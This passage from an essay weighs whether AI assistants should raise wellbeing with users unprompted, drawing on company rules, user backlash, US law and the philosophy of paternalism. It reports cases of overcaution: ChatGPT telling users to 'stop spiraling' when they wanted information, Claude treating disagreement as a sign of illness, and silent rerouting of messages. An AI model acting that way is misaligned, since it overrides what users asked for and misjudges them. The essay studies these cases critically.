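None of this is screening in the medical sense. Claude is supposed to stay alert in every conversation, but neither company tells its assistant to ask every user a standard question or to act on a score. The classifier behind Claude's crisis banner comes closer to screening.

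When the cue is strong, the rules call for a statement of concern instead of a question, so they don't quite amount to cue-based inquiry either. The difference matters to a user who is fine, because "How are you holding up?" gives them a chance to say so, whereas "I'm concerned about your safety" implies that the assistant has already reached a conclusion.

### How users reacted to unrequested concern

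Two episodes in 2025 show what can happen when companies put rules like these into practice. In the first, in late summer, users discovered that Anthropic was adding hidden text to their messages to Claude once a conversation grew long. Some got Claude to repeat the text and posted it online. In it, Anthropic told Claude to watch for signs that the user might unknowingly be experiencing mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality, and to share any concerns openly. People complained that Claude had begun to question their mental health during ordinary creative or technical work.

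By January 2026, Anthropic named this "long conversation reminder" in its prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 and described it as a way to help Claude remember its instructions. The same prompt says that reasonable disagreement with Claude is not detachment from reality. The Opus 5 prompts add that Claude should raise concerns kindly, without going back over the conversation or its own earlier behaviour. Both lines seem to be there because Claude had treated disagreement as a sign that the user was unwell, although Anthropic doesn't say so.

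The reminder depended on the conversation's length, not on anything the user had said. Anthropic had some reason for this, since delusions can develop gradually over a long chat, and mpathic found that models' advice tended to get worse as conversations went on. But most people in long conversations are well. Suppose that one long conversation in 1,000 involves someone who is losing touch with reality, and that Claude notices 90% of these people and wrongly expresses concern to 2% of everyone else. It would then express concern to about 21 people in every 1,000, of whom about one would be losing touch with reality. These numbers are invented, but when an illness is rare, an instruction to look for it can easily lead to mostly mistaken expressions of concern.

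The second episode began in early September 2025, when OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a slower model that reasons before it replies, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, paying subscribers noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, explained that the system switched models message by message and that ChatGPT would say which model was answering if the user asked. Many subscribers objected that OpenAI was treating them like children, and some said that even mildly emotional messages had triggered the switch.

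Anthropic has since handled a different kind of rerouting more openly. Safeguards on subjects such as cybersecurity send some requests for its Fable models to Opus 5 instead. The Opus 5 prompt includes instructions for Claude to explain this to confused users, along with Anthropic's statement that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Someone whose message about a bad week goes to another model would probably find a similar explanation useful.

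These complaints show that some people resent unrequested concern, but not how many do. Someone who felt insulted has more reason to post than someone who felt mildly comforted, and people who noticed nothing don't post.

The complaints also mix several grievances. OpenAI had removed a popular older model, GPT-4o, in August and brought it back after protests, so its admirers would have resented any switch to another model. In the text it added, Anthropic also told Claude to avoid flattery and be more critical of users' ideas, which could annoy people for reasons unrelated to mental health. In both episodes, users had to work out for themselves what had changed, which may explain some of the anger.

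OpenAI has since said it wants ChatGPT to connect signs of danger "without overreacting in ordinary conversations". That is the right aim, but OpenAI doesn't say how often ChatGPT overreacts.

### What the law requires

State legislators have focused mainly on companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer those users to a crisis service. It does not require operators to look for distress that users have not expressed.

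New York's law defines a companion as a system that remembers earlier sessions, keeps up a dialogue about personal matters, and asks emotional questions that the user did not prompt. The law excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so the maker of a general-purpose assistant can argue that it doesn't apply.

That argument would get weaker if the assistant began asking users how they felt. It might already have the other two features, since several assistants remember earlier chats and many people talk to them about their lives. A law meant to protect people in distress therefore gives makers a small reason not to ask about it. The reason is small because operators can comply fairly easily, by detecting suicidal statements, referring users to crisis services, and regularly reminding them that they are not talking to a human.

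California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, has a wider definition. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, but a general-purpose assistant has many other uses. Operators must have a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content and must publish details of it. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

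From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Like Facebook's count of calls to emergency services, this count doesn't measure whether any of the referrals helped.

The California law also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". This is the closest either companion law comes to screening, since the best-known methods are questionnaires. But the phrase appears in the reporting rules, and the duty to refer someone still depends on what the user expresses, so the law probably does not require operators to give everyone a questionnaire.

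Illinois's 2025 law on AI in therapy bans companies from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for paperwork and some other support, but not to communicate with clients as a therapist would or to detect emotions or mental states. The law doesn't cover a general-purpose assistant unless someone offers its conversations as therapy. A client's AI assistant may therefore have instructions to watch for signs of mania, even though the client's therapist can't use AI to do the same.

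The law's definition of therapy includes services to improve someone's mental health, which could cover a lot. Asking one stressed programmer how they are doing is very unlikely to count as therapy. A weekly check-in with exercises for low mood, advertised as a way to feel better, would be much more likely to count.

Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, describe a New York bill that would stop chatbots from holding discussions suited to licensed professionals, and say that similar ideas are gaining support in other states. Such a rule would give companies good reason to keep their assistants from asking about mood at all, since an honest answer might lead to a conversation the assistant isn't allowed to have.

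### When a wellbeing check becomes a medical device

In the United States, software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Congress has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosis or treatment. Regulators infer the maker's intention largely from its claims and the product's design.

Saying "that sounds like a lot of pressure" clearly does not make an assistant a medical device. It looks much more like one if it gives someone the PHQ-9, adds up the score and reports that they probably have moderate depression. Cases in between are less clear, and the Food and Drug Administration has said that it does not intend to enforce its device requirements against some low-risk functions, such as a checklist of symptoms that suggests possible conditions and when to see a doctor. European Union law also starts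 from the maker's intended purpose, but its definition of a device explicitly includes predicting disease, which could cover software intended to estimate a user's risk of depression from their messages, even if the user never saw the estimate.

Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models not to diagnose anyone. This is good advice whatever the law says, and it also helps keep their assistants from being regulated as medical devices. Facebook had a similar reason to insist that its suicide detection was not health screening.

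These rules may also discourage useful research. A company that published its software's sensitivity and specificity for depression would be supplying evidence that the software is meant to detect it. It is legally safer to describe the same software as a way to make conversations more supportive. Nobody outside the company can then check the software's accuracy, which is one of the first things a screening panel would ask about.

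The table sets out what each body of law requires:

| Law | Does it cover general-purpose assistants? | Response to stated distress | Search for unstated distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, AI companions | Doubtful, but more likely if they ask unprompted emotional questions | Crisis referral for suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Not required |
| California, Senate Bill 243 | Arguably | Crisis referral for suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Not required |
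| Illinois, AI in therapy | Only if someone offers them as therapy | Not required | Not required, and therapists may not use AI for it |
| US medical device rules | Only functions intended for diagnosis, treatment or prevention | Not required | Not required, but a diagnostic test may need approval |

### How lawsuits encourage blanket referrals

The companion laws require few referrals from a general-purpose assistant, but lawsuits can push its maker to give many more. Miers and Yeh, of the University of Akron's law school, explain that if a company may be liable for any conversation that someone later links to a suicide, it can't know in advance which conversations those will be. Giving out the 988 crisis line number costs the company almost nothing and gives it something to show a court. So it will give the number to people who never mentioned suicide, or end the conversation.

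In the earlier example, the threshold formula gave a gentle question a threshold of 5%, based on 1 point of irritation and 19 points of benefit. Suppose a company gets the full 19 points of benefit from avoiding a lawsuit but bears only a tenth of the user's irritation. Its threshold falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 19), or about 0.5%. Even if the company calculates its own interests correctly, its threshold is about a tenth of what it should be from the user's point of view.

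Referrals may not protect companies as much as they hope. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, but the family's complaint is mainly about what else ChatGPT told him.

The family also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company did not step in. Detecting distress without acting on it can therefore become evidence against a company. Lawyers might conclude that a company should either act on every flag or not look for distress at all. Acting on every flag would be bad for users because many flags are wrong, and not looking would miss the many people in danger who only hint at it.

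Miers and Yeh think blanket referrals also harm the people who receive them. They argue that giving someone a hotline number at the first mention of distress can cause shame or deepen hopelessness, and that people often turn to a chatbot because they want something other than a crisis line. They mention Question, Persuade, Refer, a suicide prevention method that puts trust and open conversation before the offer of help. Their view is plausible, but without a trial of unrequested referrals it is hard to know how much harm these referrals do.

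Two studies suggest, but do not show, that chatbots help. In a study of more than 1,000 users of the chatbot Replika, 30 people said that it had helped them avoid suicide. In a survey of people aged 12 to 21, 13% had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those found it helpful. Both results rely on self-reports, and people badly harmed by a chatbot would be less likely to take part. The results also concern people who chose to talk about their feelings, so they are weak evidence about someone who only wanted a spreadsheet formula.

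Miers and Yeh want lawmakers to consider a liability shield similar to Section 230, the American law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. They argue that liability discourages companies from working on better detection, because any such work creates legal risk when some users inevitably harm themselves. They also oppose imposing clinical rules on general-purpose chatbots, including duties to report people, because fear of forced intervention already keeps some people from asking for help.

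OpenAI's record doesn't fit the argument about investment very well. GPT-5 improved greatly on difficult mental health conversations between August and October 2025, in the weeks after the Raine family sued. OpenAI had other reasons to improve, and the lawsuit may have had nothing to do with it, but the threat of liability did not stop the work.

A broad liability shield would also protect a company whose assistant had encouraged someone to die, which is hard to justify. A narrower one could protect a company whose assistant asks a reasonable question, or sensibly decides not to give a helpline number, but leave it liable for such encouragement and for dangerous instructions. This would resemble the "Good Samaritan" laws that protect bystanders who give first aid in good faith. Courts would still have to decide what counts as reasonable, and the evidence on asking about distress would not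 help them much.

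## Is it disrespectful to ask?

The ChatGPT subscribers who felt that OpenAI was treating them like children were objecting to paternalism, which means acting for a person's good whether or not they agree. The objection doesn't depend on measurable harm. A user could leave a conversation with working code and still have good reason to resent how the assistant spoke to them.

### Does a question interfere with anything?

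In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for an act to be paternalistic: it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented to it, and the only reason for it is the belief that it will do them good.

An unrequested question about wellbeing meets the second condition and usually the third, but it hardly seems to meet the first. Dworkin's clear cases of interference are threatening force, lying, withholding information that someone has a right to, and imposing requirements or conditions. Asking "How are you holding up?" is none of these. The person with the spreadsheet still gets the formula and can ignore the question. By this definition, asking is not paternalistic towards any of the three users, though it may be tactless.

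Asking can become disrespectful depending on what else the assistant does. If it withholds the formula until the user says how they feel, it is imposing a condition. If it refuses to answer the person who lost a job, it may be withholding something they have a right to know. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their assistants to refuse in that case, which looks much more paternalistic than asking a question.

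Under the third condition, a company that gives out a helpline number only to protect itself in court is not being paternalistic, because it is acting for its own good, though that hardly makes it more respectful.

In *Paternalism and Rights*, Groll (2018) argues that competent adults have a right that others not act purely for their good without their authorisation. In his example, Fatima is ruining her hearing at loud concerts and ignores her doctors' warnings, so her friend Rob hides her car keys. Groll thinks Rob would also wrong her if she needed to borrow his car and he hid his own keys, even though that wouldn't violate her property rights. If Groll is right, an AI company can't show that its assistant respects users just by saying that it owns the software and nobody has a right to an answer from it.

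Groll doesn't want to condemn presents and surprise parties, and points out that people can usually presume others would welcome a kindness. An assistant can plausibly presume the same about a sympathetic remark to the programmer with the threatening boss, but not after the programmer replies that they just want the code fixed. If it asks again, it is acting for the programmer's good while knowing they don't want it to.

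### Checking whether someone means it

Dworkin explains soft paternalism with an example from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to walk across a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because nobody there speaks his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway.

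Joel Feinberg, the philosopher most associated with this distinction, thought it permissible to step in when someone isn't acting fully voluntarily, as long as one respects the choice if it proves voluntary. He listed depression among the things that can make a choice less voluntary. This gives an assistant a good reason to check on the person who lost a job. The assistant also has an easier task than the bystander at the bridge, because it can simply ask.

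Refusing to answer that person no matter how they reply goes further than soft paternalism allows. But the refusal has another justification, which is that an assistant can't tell whether the reply is true and will give the same answer to everyone who types the same words. Dworkin calls a rule impure paternalism when it restricts more people than it protects, and this refusal restricts everyone who sends that message in order to protect a few of them.

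The other two users aren't about to do anything dangerous, so a soft paternalist has no risky choice to check. Some users' silence may well not be fully voluntary, because depression makes people withdraw and expect that nothing will help. But using this as a reason to ask assumes that the user is depressed, which the assistant doesn't know beforehand. If it justified questioning the spreadsheet user, it would justify questioning everybody.

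Dworkin also describes a contractual approach, which justifies an interference if suitably informed people would agree to it in advance. Since anyone can become depressed, perhaps everyone would agree to brief steps to prevent suicide. Most people would probably accept a question after a strong cue. They would be much less likely to agree to weekly questions about their mood once they knew how often the software would be wrong and how little evidence there is that asking helps.

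Feinberg was mainly writing about what the law may forbid, so his limits may not apply to a company that only asks questions. Richard Arneson notes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg even accepted that a government might tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking.

### Doubting the user's judgement

On Seana Shiffrin's account, which Groll quotes, people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement or agency for someone else's, on a matter that is legitimately that person's to control, because they think their own is better. Paternalism in this sense doesn't require force or restriction.

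"How are you holding up?" passes this test fairly well because it asks for the user's own judgement, while "You seem depressed and should see someone" fails it. Asking the spreadsheet user about their mood substitutes the assistant's judgement for theirs in a subtler way. The user has decided that the conversation is about a formula, and the assistant decides that it should also be about their mood. The substitution is small, but the user gave no cue that would excuse it.

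Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that even offering someone reasons can be paternalistic. This happens when the offer comes from distrust of their ability to run their life, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on something that is theirs to decide. A lot of well-meant advice fits this description. The programmer surely knows that stress is unpleasant and that talking to someone might help, and an assistant that explains this implies that they hadn't thought of it.

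*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, agrees that persuasion can be disrespectful, but holds that such persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. By that test, whether it is wrong to give a programmer advice depends on whether the programmer would welcome it, which the assistant has to guess.

| Account | Wants a formula | Has a threatening boss | Lost a job, then asked a worrying question |
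|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Asking isn't paternalistic if the user can ignore it | Same | Asking isn't, but refusing to answer may be |
| Feinberg's soft paternalism | No dangerous choice to check | No dangerous choice to check | Supports checking |
| Shiffrin | Mildly objectionable, since it overrides the user's choice of subject | Fine if the assistant asks for the user's own view | Asking is fine, but presuming the answer isn't |
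| Tsai | Intrusive, though hardly insulting if everyone gets the question | Advice may well insult | Advice may insult, but far more is at stake |

The accounts disagree most about the spreadsheet user. Asking that user about distress is slightly objectionable on Shiffrin's and Tsai's accounts, but not at all under Dworkin's conditions. None of the three gives a strong reason against asking the person who lost a job one open question.

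### The duty to help

Most people accept that someone who can save a drowning child by getting wet has to do it. Similarly, if asking a question takes a few seconds and might lead a suicidal person to help, staying silent looks hard to defend.

But someone who rescues a drowning child can see that the child is in danger. Nobody thinks a person walking along a beach must check on every swimmer, though calling to one who is splashing strangely seems only decent. The duty to help therefore supports asking the person who lost a job much more strongly than asking the person with the spreadsheet. Asking takes little effort from the assistant's maker, but that is a poor reason to risk irritating or embarrassing users. The duty also applies only if asking helps, which the screening trials have not established.

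A better argument for asking is that people's silence is weak evidence of what they want, because shame keeps some of them quiet. An assistant may also be easier to answer than a person. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,894 people to recall a recent emotional experience and imagine sharing it. On average, participants expected a human listener to be more supportive than a chatbot but also considerably more judgmental. In each of three studies, between 63% and 76% preferred to tell the chatbot, though the alternative was a stranger, not a friend or therapist.

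*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI companies should train assistants to serve users' long-term wellbeing, criticizes many assistants for treating respect for autonomy as doing whatever the prompt says. The criticism is fair, because people usually care about more than what they request. But the paper also acknowledges that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it. And someone who asks for a formula may not want to discuss the other things they care about with the assistant.

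### Is an assistant like a friend?

A friend who heard about the threatening boss and said nothing would seem cold. Under its constitution, Claude should care for users without being paternalistic. People expect roughly the same of a good friend, so perhaps an assistant should speak up too.

Tsai's *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* explains why the comparison is difficult. Asking about someone's health can be kind from a friend but creepy from an acquaintance. Friends share a history, know and trust each other, and are vulnerable to each other. People deliberately let friends see their weaknesses, so a friend's worry doesn't usually feel like an insult.

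Tsai considers the objection that friends are entitled to step in only because they know more, so a stranger with the same information would be equally entitled. If that were right, an assistant with a good memory might be entitled too, because it can hold more details of a user's worries than most friends do. Tsai replies that the relationship matters in itself. That seems correct here, because a user who has confided in an assistant for a year has made themselves vulnerable to it, and it has not done the same in return.

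Friends differ from assistants in more practical ways too:

- A friend may know that the programmer says this about the boss every month. An assistant meeting the remark for the first time can't tell.
- You can tell a friend to stop asking. An assistant may forget by the next chat, although a setting that switched off such questions would be more reliable than most friends.
- A friend who asks may end up on the phone until two in the morning. Because of that, friends tend to ask when they mean it, which is part of what makes the question comforting. The same question from an assistant commits nobody to anything.

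A librarian is a less flattering comparison for an AI assistant, but a better one. Few people would call it an intrusion if a librarian saw a reader crying and asked whether they were all right. The librarian has no relationship with the reader, but the tears are visible, and a decent librarian asks only once and accepts "I'm fine" as an answer. Readers would complain if the librarian asked everyone who borrowed a cookbook, whether or not they seemed upset.

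An assistant's question, unlike a friend's, may also draw people towards AI and away from other people. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues had participants chat for five minutes about an emotional experience with either a chatbot or another participant. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose a chatbot next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily chats shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. These are stated preferences, and the study doesn't establish that anyone dropped a friend. Still, an assistant that turns a chat about code into a personal one could start that shift in someone who hadn't gone looking for it.

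### What did the user agree to?

A patient who sees a doctor about a sore knee expects questions about their health, but someone who asks an AI assistant for a formula has not agreed to anything similar. Accepting a company's terms of service is poor evidence that a user would welcome a question about their mood, because few people read such long documents.

Experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest that choice affects how people receive emotional support. Participants first said whether they wanted a chatbot or a human, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. People who wanted the chatbot and got it felt more empathy from it and enjoyed the conversation more than people who talked to a human. People who wanted a human but got the chatbot mostly rated it no higher than others rated a human. Yet a language model scored the chatbot's replies as equally empathetic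 in both groups.

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to discuss their feelings with somebody. The spreadsheet user has not, so they might well react worse to unrequested sympathy, but the experiments didn't test that.

### What a work request gives away

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, an assistant could wrong this user without asking anything. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) summarises the theory as the view that privacy is violated when personal information flows beyond its intended social context. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the type of information, the setting, who receives it and on what terms. A patient loses no privacy by telling a doctor about sleepless nights, but does if the doctor tells the patient's employer.

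*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help draft an email requesting sick leave. She hasn't described her role at work, her relationship with her manager or her general health, but a language model can plausibly infer something about all three. She shared what she wrote so that the assistant could draft an email. An estimate of her mental state is health information she never shared, and the norms of office correspondence don't provide for it. On Nissenbaum's theory, producing that estimate could wrong Alice even if she never hears about it.

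One objection is that any attentive reader notices things. A colleague who proofreads Alice's email may notice that she sounds exhausted, and there is nothing wrong with that, though keeping a file on her moods would be different. Monteiro and colleagues distinguish between generating an inference, retaining it and passing it on, which answers most of the objection. An assistant that softens one reply because of an impression, then discards the impression, acts much like the colleague, but storing a score is closer to keeping a file.

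Assistants already store a lot of information about their users. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, which found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked. For 35% of the users, these memories included health information.

### How users feel about it

Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer about them from their own chats. Most reacted with curiosity. Across 215 inferences, their average comfort was about 4 out of 5, and several said they would use such a tool to learn about themselves. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

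Comfort fell furthest, to 1.74, for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. One participant, on reading that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She hadn't expected the software to work this out from what she had written, though she didn't think it was wrong. Another participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember "any sort of emotional things", and the spreadsheet user might say the same.

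The study's 18 participants were familiar with AI, so they can't represent everyone. They had also volunteered to see these inferences, so an assistant that brought up a user's loneliness while helping with a spreadsheet would be more surprising than the study was.

People also care who receives the information. Participants were fairly comfortable with the AI platform using the inferences (3.75 out of 5), but much less comfortable with advertisers (2.58) or outside services that act on the user's behalf (2.34) doing so. Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* and found that safeguards such as anonymisation mattered more than how trustworthy the recipient was.

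Some people would object more to being asked about their distress if they better understood the privacy risks. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Participants wrongly believed that the law protected these chats as it protects therapy sessions. They also tended to worry less about emotional disclosures than about financial details or their location. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that users accept being asked.

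People also struggle to predict how much they are revealing. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had one AI model play users with known profiles and another try to reconstruct those profiles from a single conversation. The second model recovered 33% to 41% of each profile. The most distressed users and the longest conversations didn't reveal noticeably more than the rest. But the conversations were artificial. They were also about mental health, so requests for code would presumably reveal much less.

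### The interest in not knowing

Some people would rather not be told. A student may half suspect that they are depressed and have decided to get through their exams before thinking about it. An assistant that tells them what their messages suggest takes that decision away from them. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants had a similar experience when an inference about persevering under strain reminded her of a hard period of caring for someone while studying. She said she was uncomfortable partly because she hadn't expected to see it.

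The interest in not knowing is weaker for depression than for an untreatable genetic disease, because people who learn they are depressed can do something about it. But software that tried to diagnose depression from requests for code would often be wrong, and nobody benefits from a false diagnosis. An open question avoids most of this problem because it doesn't give the student a diagnosis, and they can say they're fine and go back to revising.

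### Is silent detection worse than asking?

An assistant that asks after noticing a cue has already made an inference, but asking at least shows the user that it has noticed something and lets them correct it. The participant who objected to the inference about her isolation also wanted to be able to tell ChatGPT that it had misread a one-off request as a habit. When an assistant detects distress without saying so, users can't correct the inference or consent to it because they don't know about it.

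Silent detection doesn't interrupt or embarrass anyone, but that isn't enough to make it respectful. A friend whose diary is secretly read would be right to object, even if the reading caused no distress.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a test for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. A nudge limits autonomy if the person would reject its influence after learning about it, and the nudge would then stop working. A gentler tone for the stressed programmer would probably pass this test, because few people would mind finding out about it. But a hidden score that changed which questions the assistant would answer might fail.

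Silently detecting distress is less disrespectful than asking about it if the result only shapes the next reply, but more disrespectful if the company keeps the result or acts on it without telling the user. Samaritans Radar acted on its guesses in this way when it sent them to followers. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), a paper on a system that infers users' motives from their behaviour, recommends explicit consent and warns that people may dislike being "perceived" by an AI, especially if its insights sound critical.

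### Children and employees

Mill thought that anyone who interferes with a competent adult for the adult's own good has to justify it, while with a child, those who object to the interference have to justify their objection. Shiffrin wouldn't call it paternalism to treat a child as a child. These views make it easier to defend asking a 13-year-old about distress, and an assistant could justifiably ask on a weaker cue than it would need with an adult.

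But an assistant isn't the child's parent. Groll gives the example of a father who keeps his ten-year-old daughter away from a loud concert, and stipulates that he is entitled to make that decision. It isn't obvious that a software company has the same authority. A 17-year-old is also quite different from a ten-year-old. Tsai observes that people approaching adulthood can experience even loving help from their parents as a threat to their independence, and may feel this more strongly about help from a company. Asking a teenager how they are also doesn't settle whether to tell anyone else.

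Even a harmless question may be risky to answer on a workplace account. Suppose the programmer's boss pays for the assistant. If the company's administrators can read the chats, an honest reply to "How are you holding up?" makes information about the programmer's mental health available to the boss who is threatening to fire them. In Nissenbaum's terms, health information has flowed into an employment context. The programmer may also have had no choice about using the assistant. Asking a caring question could then be less respectful than fixing the code without asking, unless the assistant first explains who can read the answer.

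### One rule for millions of people

An assistant's habits affect far more people than a tactless friend's do. The earlier 5% threshold for a gentle question included only irritation as a harm (1 point, against 19 points of good). If the disrespect of a needless question adds another point of harm, the threshold rises to 2 / (2 + 19), or about 10%. Followers of Immanuel Kant would reject this arithmetic because they don't think benefits to some people can justify disrespect to others. But they object mainly to lies and force, and an honest question that people can ignore involves neither.

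A check-in for every user, like the survey that a whole school class filled in, would single nobody out, which may be an advantage. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that state paternalism is in one respect better than paternalism between individuals, because general laws don't single people out and so carry less risk of stigma. Tsai similarly thinks that a personal remark about someone's spending causes more resentment than a government campaign telling everyone to save. But a check-in for every user would also bother far more people for no reason.

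An assistant that responds to cues loses this advantage. Its remark can feel as personal as a friend's, but the user doesn't have the relationship with it that makes such a remark welcome from a friend.

It also matters who writes the rule. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, discusses whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should decide what flourishing means. When a legislature makes people wear seat belts, it has to publish the law, and voters can vote its members out. Anthropic and OpenAI publish many of their rules, though Anthropic's long conversation reminder was hidden at first. Users didn't elect the people who write these companies' rules.

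## How do the possible policies compare?

An AI company could have its assistant keep strictly to the task, respond only to distress that users state, ask when it notices signs of distress, offer check-ins that users switch on, or give everyone a questionnaire. Nobody seems to have compared these five policies in an experiment, or published a trial in which a general-purpose assistant brings up wellbeing unprompted with people who came for something else. The existing evidence comes mostly from interviews, surveys and experiments with people who had agreed to talk about themselves.

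### Keeping to the task

Under this policy, the assistant would fix the programmer's code and ignore the remark about the boss. Some companies might adopt it out of fear of lawsuits. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* warns that liability could lead companies to stop their chatbots from discussing mental health at all.

A better argument for silence is that asking could lead users to rely on AI for emotional support. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that people often start getting such support without planning to, much as colleagues become friends. Someone wants help with a tense email, complains about a co-worker, gets a warm reply and returns for more support. In the 28-day study run with OpenAI, daily personal chats lowered people's preference for confiding in humans by 10.3% and raised their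 preference for AI by 11.6%, while impersonal chats changed neither much. So an assistant that keeps a chat about code impersonal may help preserve the user's preference for confiding in people.

But a month of daily personal conversations is much more exposure than one question about a boss. Shi and colleagues also recommend that assistants notify users when a conversation shifts from a task to emotional support, and occasionally encourage them to talk to a friend, a relative or a professional. An assistant that did this would be the one raising the subject.

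The main argument against silence is that the assistant gives up an easy chance to check on someone who may be in danger, such as the user who lost a job.

### Responding to what users say

For more than a decade, search engines have shown crisis numbers to people who search for suicide, according to Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI. Similarly, the companion chatbot laws in New York and California require a response only to what users express.

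Saltz and Leibowicz compared the public policies of six AI companies as of February 2026. Most of the companies agreed on giving out crisis contacts but differed on what else their assistants should say. Google's Gemini showed crisis resources and stopped the conversation if it judged a request very likely to involve suicide or self-harm. ChatGPT also offered "grounding" exercises, which calm people by turning their attention to their surroundings.

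If an assistant waits for users to mention distress, they decide whether to discuss it, and distress is easiest to recognise when users state it explicitly. But some people never mention it. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Asked why they had turned to AI instead of a person, 62% said they didn't want to burden or worry anyone, 28% had thought their problem wasn't serious enough for a professional, and 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional.

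These answers can support either side. People with such strong reasons for hiding distress may hide it from an assistant too. Yet everyone in the survey had told an assistant something, often to avoid telling a person. An assistant that waits may therefore miss fewer people than a doctor who waits, but because the survey included only people who had confided in AI, it can't be used to estimate how many others never do.

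### Asking after a cue

Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to this policy, although their rules favour stating concern over asking a question when the cue is strong. NICE's advice to health workers is a clearer example.

One possible model for asking users about distress is Question, Persuade, Refer, a method described by Saltz and Leibowicz. It trains ordinary people as "gatekeepers" to ask someone whether they are thinking of hurting themselves, persuade them to accept help, and direct them to it. Before a March 2026 workshop on AI and suicide prevention, one person the organisers consulted suggested that chatbots could do the same job. The idea is appealing because a gatekeeper doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. But a human gatekeeper can also sit with someone until help arrives, which a chatbot can't do.

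Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who held the focus groups on trusted contacts, also wants chatbots to connect users with other people rather than act as therapists. In an interview with the psychiatrist Allen Frances, *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), she says that a chatbot should first work out how urgent the situation is. Someone who plans to act today needs help getting through the next ten minutes and a connection to a crisis line, while someone whose suicidal thoughts come and go needs a different reply. An assistant probably couldn't tell these people apart without asking, so her advice is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rule against safety assessment questions.

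An assistant that waits for a cue before asking directs its question to people who are more likely to need it, and their answers can correct a wrong guess. The policy depends on the assistant judging cues reasonably well, and ChatGPT has judged them poorly. According to Entrepreneur, users complained that ChatGPT kept telling them to "take a breath" and "stop spiraling" when they only wanted information. Some felt "infantilized", and some cancelled their subscriptions. 9to5Mac reports that the model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could seem overbearing or make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions.

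In March 2026, OpenAI replaced a model that had been telling people how they felt. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), says the new model reflects user feedback on tone and has fewer needless caveats. Telling people how they feel is worse than asking them, but the episode shows how easily a model trained to notice distress can infer it in users who aren't distressed.

*Watching AI Think* (2026) comes closest to testing unrequested concern. Participants talked to a chatbot about either a habit they wanted to change or a problem with their feelings. One version of the chatbot displayed supportive, empathetic "thinking" before it replied, and many participants felt that it cared about them. But some who were discussing a habit found the sympathy unnecessary, and some who saw chatbots as tools called it "patronizing" or "weird". These people were discussing a personal goal, so someone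 who wants a spreadsheet formula might like the sympathy even less.

### Check-ins that users switch on

In *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had mental health conditions such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder and used chatbots for support. One man with depression wanted a scheduled daily check-in with a fixed set of questions. Others wanted regular check-ins or symptom checklists, partly because long replies are tiring to read when you are anxious.

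A check-in that the user has asked for avoids most objections about paternalism. The user could choose the questions and the time, and turn the check-ins off. Choice may also make the support feel better, as it did in the earlier experiments by Shi and colleagues.

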